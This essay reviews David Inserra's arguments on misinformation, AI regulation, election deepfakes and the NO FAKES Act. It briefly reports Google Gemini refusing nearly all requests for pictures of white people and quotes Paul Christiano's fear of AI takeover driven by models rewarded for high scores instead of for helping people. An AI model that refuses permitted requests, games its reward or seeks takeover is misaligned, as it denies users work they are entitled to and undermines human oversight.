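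One of the reviewers, Gaurav Sood, later tested the effect on party differences. In *A Measurement Gap?*, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025) randomly assigned 1,253 people to different versions of nine questions on topics such as Barack Obama's birthplace and global warming. With questions like those in commercial polls, people were 35 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the truth suited their party. The gap fell to 21 points when the questions offered a "don't know" option and discouraged guessing.

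Inserra is therefore right that many polls exaggerate false belief. The review shows that these polls measured belief poorly, but it doesn't show that better polls would find almost nobody misinformed. Shen and colleagues also found that partisans know less about politics than the polls suggest. People without firm beliefs may be easier to both correct and mislead than committed believers.

### Effects on behaviour

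Inserra argues that even people who sincerely hold a false belief may not behave very differently because of it. He cites the movement that blames the US government for the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its members said the government would kill thousands of its own citizens to get its way, yet they held public conferences about it, which people who feared for their lives would not do. He adds that most people encounter false claims that fit what they already think, so the claims reinforce their views rather than change them.

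His most detailed example is Russia's campaign in the 2016 election. By the estimates he cites, Russia spent about $150,000 through Facebook channels, while the Clinton and Trump campaigns spent about $81 million on Facebook advertising. Up to 126 million people may have come across the Russian material on Facebook. Researchers found that exposure on Twitter was concentrated among strongly Republican users and found no evidence that it changed attitudes or votes.

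This is good evidence against the idea that Russian posts got Trump elected. It is weaker evidence about misinformation in general, because people may trust a friend or a party leader more than a stranger's account. Inserra also stresses how hard it is to measure the effect of misinformation on behaviour. That difficulty is as much a reason to doubt his confidence that the harm is small as it is to doubt confident claims of harm.

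### The moral panic argument

Inserra argues that so many educated people believe in the threat of misinformation, uncertain as it is, because elites have always feared new ways for ordinary people to speak. He draws on Jacob Mchangama's history of free speech, which contrasts Athens, where all male citizens could address the assembly, with Rome, where political speech belonged to an elite. Cicero blamed the fall of Athens on the "immoderate liberty" of its assemblies. In Inserra's account, the Catholic Church, monarchs and revolutionaries later voiced similar fears, and the alarm over social media is the latest case.

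The polls he cites don't fit this explanation well. In one, about 80 per cent of Americans called the spread of false information a major problem, and in another, 55 per cent wanted the federal government to restrict false information online. He could reply that the public learned this fear from its leaders, but the polls can't show that. Whether the present alarm is exaggerated depends on the evidence about exposure and behaviour, not on a history of exaggerated alarms.

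History supports Inserra's case better as a warning about what can go wrong when officials decide what is false. Two recent examples illustrate the danger, though neither shows that misinformation is harmless. During Florida's 2024 referendum on abortion rights, the state's health department threatened television stations that ran an advertisement for the measure, calling the ad false and dangerous to women's health. A judge ruled that the state could not excuse censorship by calling political speech false. During the pandemic, officials and journalists dismissed the theory that the virus had leaked from a laboratory, and some platforms banned discussion of it. Inserra now describes the origin of the virus as an open question.

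### His remedies

Inserra wants people to answer misinformation with more argument instead of suppressing it. He takes two rules from Jonathan Rauch's book *Kindly Inquisitors*: nobody gets the final say, and nobody's claim is true merely because of who they are. As in his 2024 guide, he wants companies to give users more choice over what they see. He also wants them to leave fact-checking to a wide range of users, as Wikipedia does and as Community Notes is meant to. By October 2026, however, six AI note-writers run by X itself dominated its version of Community Notes, according to Renée DiResta, who researches online influence campaigns. Inserra is cautious about training people to spot falsehoods, because without "intellectual humility" they may come to distrust everything. Pfänder and Altay share this worry, and think their results support fact-checking by crowds.

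Inserra asks Congress to stop paying for research, ratings and labels aimed at misinformation. One count put federal grants focused on misinformation at $267 million between fiscal years 2021 and 2024. They included about $5.75 million for Meedan, a nonprofit, to build tools against narratives such as "undermining trust in mainstream media". Distrust of the media is a political opinion, and sometimes a reasonable one, so it is a poor target for public money. But a general ban would also stop public funding for the better surveys and studies of behaviour that Inserra's own criticisms show are needed. He would leave that work to private funders.

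### The exchange with Eliot Higgins

Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, replied in June 2025 with *Claims that Online Misinformation Fears Are Overblown*, an article for Byline Times. He agreed that people use the word "misinformation" loosely, but thought Inserra was wrong to see the danger as a few false claims online. Higgins worries instead about "disordered discourse", in which whole communities hold beliefs that reinforce one another and treat disagreement as betrayal. His examples include QAnon, the conspiracy theory about a secret ring of child abusers in high office, and the denial of war crimes. He argued that more speech won't correct a belief once it has become part of someone's identity.

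Higgins also thought Inserra's idea of freedom was too narrow. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin distinguished negative liberty, which is freedom from interference, from positive liberty, which Higgins described as the freedom to act meaningfully in the world. On this view, people who are constantly manipulated are not free just because nobody censors them. They also need to be able to reason and weigh competing claims.

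In reply, Inserra pointed out on the Cato Institute's blog that his paper had included the definitions Higgins preferred, and that they too contain the word "misleading". This answers the complaint about definitions, but Higgins's main argument doesn't depend on them.

Inserra said that he and his critics partly agreed about closed communities. He regards misinformation as a symptom of disordered discourse, not its cause, because those who believe it are mostly already disposed to. This answers his critics only in part, because misinformation could still make the discourse worse. A distrustful person may join a group because of what he already believes, then come to believe much more after a year of hearing little else. Most of the experiments Inserra could cite measure reactions to single headlines, so they can't rule this out. Higgins gave no figures on how many people live in such communities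 or how they came to join. A study that followed people from before they joined would help settle the question.

Inserra replied that Berlin himself had warned how easily rulers use positive liberty to justify domination. This is a strong objection to state policing of speech, but Higgins had not asked for that. He had written that the aim was not "to impose a single truth", and in *What to do about disinformation*, published in the Financial Times in 2023, he had argued for education over regulation. In a Cato Institute podcast, Inserra and Huddleston recommended media literacy too. But Higgins did not say who would run the "systems" he called for to make debate constructive, and Inserra has good reason to ask.

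Mike Masnick of Techdirt thought each man was partly right. In *Don't Believe What This Podcast Says About Misinformation*, recorded with Ben Whitelaw on 3 July 2025, he said that Inserra had dismissed real concerns and that Higgins was right about closed communities. He also feared that governments would use any power over misinformation against their rivals. Like Inserra, he preferred to give users more control. But user control does little for the people Higgins has in mind, because someone who sees correction as betrayal can use the same controls to block it.

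## AI-generated speech: the 2024 paper, election deepfakes and the NO FAKES bill

Inserra wanted social networks to give users more control, but anyone who leaves a network loses the audience there. In *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression*, which the Cato Institute published on 16 July 2024, he argued that this problem hardly arises with AI tools, because someone who dislikes one chatbot can open an account with another in a few minutes without losing followers. He concluded that a company's own limits on what its AI will produce threaten speech less than government rules that keep new competitors out.

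### The 2024 paper

Inserra expects regulation to protect the companies that already dominate. Licences and audits cost a start-up far more, relative to its size, than they cost Google, so large companies may welcome them. A few firms' norms would then govern what most people can produce with AI. His main evidence is that the European Union had only three of the world's 50 largest technology companies and one of the 49 private start-ups worth more than $10 billion. These figures show that Europe is behind, but they don't establish that regulation is the cause. The EU's AI Act can't explain them, because it came into force two weeks after the paper appeared, and European start-ups also have less venture capital.

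He also thinks governments use safety rules to impose values they favour. He criticised President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which invoked a law meant for wartime production to place requirements on AI developers, and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a British summit on AI safety. He also criticised a plan by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to license AI development.

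Yet his most memorable example is Google's Gemini, which refused nearly all requests for pictures of white people, even historical figures. No government had required this. Inserra points out that Google's research on Gemini cited both the order and the declaration, but the citations don't show that either one caused the refusals. Google suspended Gemini's pictures of people soon after the complaints spread, which fits his argument that customers can discipline a company without a regulator.

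AI companies often promise "alignment", meaning that their systems will act on human intentions and values. Inserra asks, "Which values are human values, and which are not?" He also asks who decides. These are good questions about politics, where people disagree and a company that trains a chatbot to avoid one side of a debate has made a choice for its users. But alignment also involves the technical problem of making a system reliably follow any chosen values, which developers would still face if everyone agreed on the values.

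Inserra attributes the fear that machines will take over to science fiction such as *The Matrix* and *The Terminator*, and treats it as part of a moral panic. By 2026 some of the technology's developers shared the fear. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, who saw a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He may be wrong, but he worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and attributing the fear to films doesn't address that concern.

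Inserra instead proposes "permissionless innovation", under which people may use a new technology by default and governments restrict it only on evidence of harm. He would treat most AI applications as "innocent until proven guilty". Governments would first enforce existing law, and he names nine federal bodies that already claim authority over AI products. Governments would also use "soft law", such as voluntary codes, certification by outside organisations and public education.

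Inserra thinks companies should stop their systems from producing malware or instructions for bioweapons, and that autonomous weapons justify extreme caution. Waiting for evidence works when the first harms are small enough to learn from, as with the email scams he mentions. The first harm from a bioweapon might not be, which is presumably why he makes an exception. But he relies on companies to enforce these limits voluntarily, and a user refused by one chatbot can try another, whether he wants a ruder joke or a recipe for a pathogen. One careless company would be enough to supply the recipe, so the limits seem to need a rule that binds every company.

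His case for soft law has a similar weakness. He complains that the experts and companies who write voluntary norms for AI have neglected free expression, and he concedes that soft law won't always get things right. He replies that competitors can challenge a bad norm more easily than a bad statute. That holds only if the norm is truly voluntary, and officials who help write it have an obvious opportunity to jawbone companies.

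Several of the policies he attacked have since failed or stalled. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and Congress has not enacted the licensing plan. The EU kept its AI Act, although the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the rules for high-risk systems. Inserra proposed that federal law should override state AI rules, but a deal to block state AI regulation for five years collapsed in 2025, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

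In 2024 Inserra praised a bill on technical standards by Senators Mark Warner and Marsha Blackburn as a more flexible approach. Blackburn, a Republican, has since published a 291-page draft AI law. According to a Cato Institute analysis, the draft would impose a "duty of care" on developers, end Section 230 and require audits for political bias, to address complaints that AI systems are unfair to conservatives. The proposed audits are better evidence than Gemini for Inserra's claim that governments will use AI rules to promote favoured values.

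### The Arizona testimony

In November 2025 Inserra testified about AI and elections to a committee of the Arizona House of Representatives. He said that he had first heard serious discussion of deepfakes in 2018, and that the disasters people had predicted at every election since had not happened.

Inserra thought the closest call came in New Hampshire in January 2024. Days before the presidential primary, political consultant Steven Kramer sent voters a phone message in an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice, urging them to "save" their votes for November. Officials quickly identified the fake, and correct information about voting was widely broadcast. The state charged Kramer with felony voter suppression, but a jury acquitted him. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined him $6 million for disguising the origin of the calls. Inserra concluded that existing systems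 and laws had "largely worked".

The systems worked better than the laws. The fast correction limited the damage without any statute, while the prosecution failed. Inserra attributes the acquittal to the peculiarities of that year's Democratic primary, which the national party had not sanctioned, and Kramer's lawyers did argue that it was not a real election. If that explains the verdict, a new law against deepfakes might have failed for the same reason, so the acquittal is weak evidence for a ban as well. The fine was for a false caller ID, and the same recording posted on a social network would have had no caller ID. Inserra said only that Kramer "faces" the fine, not that he had paid it. A fake president is bound to attract attention, but a fake county candidate posted the night before a vote might get neither a quick correction nor a fine.

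Inserra then told the committee that alarm about faked images is old. In 1911 President Taft was so annoyed by "fake Taft pictures" that his attorney general demanded an end to them, and Senator Henry Cabot Lodge proposed a law against fake photographs. Adobe Photoshop caused similar worries in 1990. People learned to live with altered photographs, and Inserra expects them to do the same with AI. The comparison is reasonable for still pictures, but people may have to adapt much faster to AI because it lets almost anyone imitate a voice or produce a video, whereas faking a photograph in 1911 took skill and time.

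He opposed both bans on deepfakes and laws that require labels. Under a broad definition of AI, a malicious fake and a minor edit would carry the same label, and viewers might come to distrust both. A label can also spoil satire. He noted that courts had struck down a California law against political deepfakes, along with similar laws elsewhere.

Defenders of labels can answer that a label does not remove any speech. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld, by eight votes to one, a requirement that political advertisements identify who is responsible for them. A notice that a candidate's voice is synthetic would place a similar burden on the advertiser. A law that covered only realistic fakes of candidates would also not require labels on minor edits, though it could still spoil satire. Inserra welcomes labels that companies adopt voluntarily, though these could cause the same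 distrust as mandatory ones, so his remaining objection is to making them compulsory.

He would rather teach people about elections and AI. Someone who knows when and where to vote is hard to fool with a message like Kramer's. That knowledge is less useful against a fake recording of a candidate taking a bribe, because the voter has to judge whether the event happened. For such cases he recommended school lessons and commercial detection tools. But detectors can be wrong, and few people will run one on every clip they see. He also accepted that if a state is unsure whether its fraud or harassment laws cover AI, it should clarify that they do.

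### The NO FAKES bill

The bill's full name is the Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act. Its lead sponsors are Blackburn and Chris Coons, a Democrat, and the 2026 version is the fourth in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on 18 June 2026. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that it passed by voice vote and that four senators expressed reservations, mostly about free speech. On 6 July, Inserra called the bill "a drastic and dangerous assault on online expression" in *NO FAKES, Real Censorship* (2026). He is right about several of its provisions but overstates the problems with others.

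The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* would give everyone a property right over "digital replicas" of their voice or appearance. State laws on the right of publicity mostly protect well-known people against commercial uses such as advertising, but the new right would cover almost any public display. It would last for ten years after death, or up to 70 if the likeness stayed in commercial use. Inserra says the bill would make it illegal to share "any computer-generated likeness" without permission, but it covers only replicas that are "highly realistic" and readily identifiable, which excludes most cartoons. Ordinary users would be liable only if they knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, that the replica was unauthorised.

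Inserra's account of the NO FAKES bill departs most from its text on AI tools. The U.S. Senate version covers only tools that people design or market mainly to make unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals", or that have little other commercial use. It expressly protects other tools that can produce replicas. An app that undresses one named actress would be illegal. Inserra imagines an app that animates old photographs, and says anyone who appears in one could get the app shut down, but the bill almost certainly would not make such a general tool illegal.

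Inserra has a better case on exceptions. The bill exempts news, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, but most of these must be "bona fide", and all except news must be "consistent with the public interest". As he says, the First Amendment imposes no such conditions. He reports that Senator Peter Welch, a co-sponsor, cited an AI-generated ad attacking a Vermont congresswoman as a reason for the bill, because the ad "was not satire". The ad might still count as criticism, but Welch's remark shows how a politician could use the conditions against an opponent.

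Inserra omits another exception, for documentaries and historical or biographical works, which allows some fiction as long as the replica doesn't pass for an authentic recording. This exception weakens his warning about AI re-enactments of events. But the bill exempts only the uses it lists, so a realistic comedy about a living person that is neither parody nor biography might not qualify. Its maker could argue in court that the First Amendment protects it, but only after someone sued.

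As Inserra says, the bill also classes the new right as intellectual property, so Section 230 would not shield online services from claims under it. Services would still not be liable for every replica on their sites, because the U.S. Senate's text generally requires a notice or court order first. Under this notice-and-takedown system, a service must remove material after a complaint or risk liability. The person complaining has to identify the post and state a good-faith belief that it is an unauthorised replica and that no exception applies. Inserra accurately calls this "one person's word".

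He says the service must then use "broad content filters" to remove all current and future content containing the replica. The actual duty is much narrower. Sites built around users' uploads must remove later uploads that match the "digital fingerprint" of the reported file, a code so specific that a false match is practically impossible. A different clip of the same fake would not match, but an identical copy would, even if the new user had posted it to warn people that it was fake.

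The size of the penalties affects how willing a service will be to leave a disputed post up. Inserra repeats a trade association's estimate that about 1,300 uploads could cost a service more than $1 billion. At the maximum of $750,000 a work, 1,334 works would come to just over $1 billion. But that maximum applies only to a service that has not made a good-faith effort to comply. Such a service would owe $5,000 for each display or copy of a work, reaching the maximum at 150. A service that made the effort but still broke the rules would owe $25,000 a work, or about $33 million for 1,334 works, unless the victims proved larger losses. A service that met the takedown conditions would owe nothing.

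Even the lower rate encourages services to delete videos. A service that receives a complaint about a video that is probably a parody owes nothing under the bill if it removes the video, but could owe $25,000 if it leaves the video up and a court rules that it isn't a parody. The Senate text limits liability to actual damages for a service that reasonably believed a video was not a digital replica, but not for one that reasonably believed it was a parody.

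Inserra bases his prediction of abuse on experience with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which set up a similar system for copyright in 1998. In studies he cites, between 5 and 70 per cent of notices were false or improper. He also cites Google's figures on Europe's "right to be forgotten", which suggest that about half of requests to remove search results are improper. This is good evidence that people make bad requests, but it also shows that a large company can examine requests and refuse them, which smaller services would find harder.

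The NO FAKES bill would deter false takedown notices more strongly than the DMCA, which lets victims recover only their losses and costs. Anyone who knowingly sent a false notice, or failed to consider the exceptions in good faith, would owe at least $25,000. Inserra argues that this penalty would be ineffective because the DMCA's has been. He dismisses it too quickly, although a user would still have to sue to collect. He is right that the process for restoring a post is burdensome, because the user must sign a counter-notice in front of a notary and the service may ignore it.

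His best argument concerns anonymity. A person who claims to be the subject of a replica could ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering the service to identify whoever posted it. The request needs only the original notice, a proposed subpoena and a sworn statement that the claimant will use the name to protect rights under the act. If the papers are in order, the clerk must issue the subpoena. No judge considers whether the claim is sound, and the Senate's text doesn't require anyone to warn the user. An official could use this procedure to learn who had posted a lawful parody of him.

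The bill's supporters have a serious reply to Inserra's claim that existing laws are enough. Coons says every American should decide how others use their voice and likeness, and more than 16,000 people signed a letter of support from the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, as Roll Call reported. If a publisher clones a narrator's voice for an audiobook that it openly labels as AI, it has deceived no listener and defamed nobody, but it has taken her work. Fraud and defamation law won't help her, and her rights under publicity law depend on her state. The American Medical Association's *Senate panel passes NO FAKES Act; AMA urges Congressional approval* raises another problem, the use of trusted voices in fake endorsements of unproven treatments. Fraud is already illegal, but prosecuting an anonymous seller takes far longer than removing a video.

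These examples justify a remedy against commercial substitutes and deceptive endorsements, but not letting a clerk issue a subpoena to identify an anonymous satirist. Congress could keep the remedy, require a judge to approve each subpoena, and protect services that reasonably conclude an exception applies.

YouTube and TikTok support the bill, which fits Inserra's theory that large companies accept rules they can afford. NetChoice, a technology industry group, opposes it, partly because it would not create a uniform national standard. The bill would leave in place state digital-replica laws that existed on 2 January 2025 and any state laws on election deepfakes.

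On 30 September 2026 Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. Ted Cruz, who had voted for the bill in committee, objected, which left it without a vote in the full Senate. According to Raw Story, he worried that it might cover satire from The Onion or the AI-generated images that Trump shares.

### Whether the First Amendment protects AI output

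In all three cases Inserra assumes that the First Amendment protects speech made with AI much as it protects other speech. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, disagrees in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating when a chatbot produces text, because the software has no such rights and its developers don't choose the words. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment does protect AI output, partly because users have a right to receive information and to use technology to speak.

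Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to hold that it was at an early stage of a lawsuit against a chatbot company over a teenager's death. She did let the company invoke its users' First Amendment rights.

Salib's argument weakens the 2024 paper most. If a model's output is nobody's speech, the government could more easily forbid a company to let its model explain how to make a pathogen. It could also more easily forbid political answers it disliked, as Inserra fears, and users' right to receive information would then be the main defence against such bans. The argument gives much less support to NO FAKES, because that bill mainly regulates people who publish replicas, and someone who posts an AI-generated video to mock a senator is still speaking.

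Performers have a better precedent in *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard* (1977). A television station had broadcast a human cannonball's entire 15-second act without his consent. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not shield the station from his publicity claim, because the broadcast threatened his ability to earn a living from the act. A cloned voice that replaces a singer on a record poses the same threat. NO FAKES would give that singer and a politician faked in an attack advertisement the same right, although the politician's clip does not pose that threat because it does not replace a paid performance.
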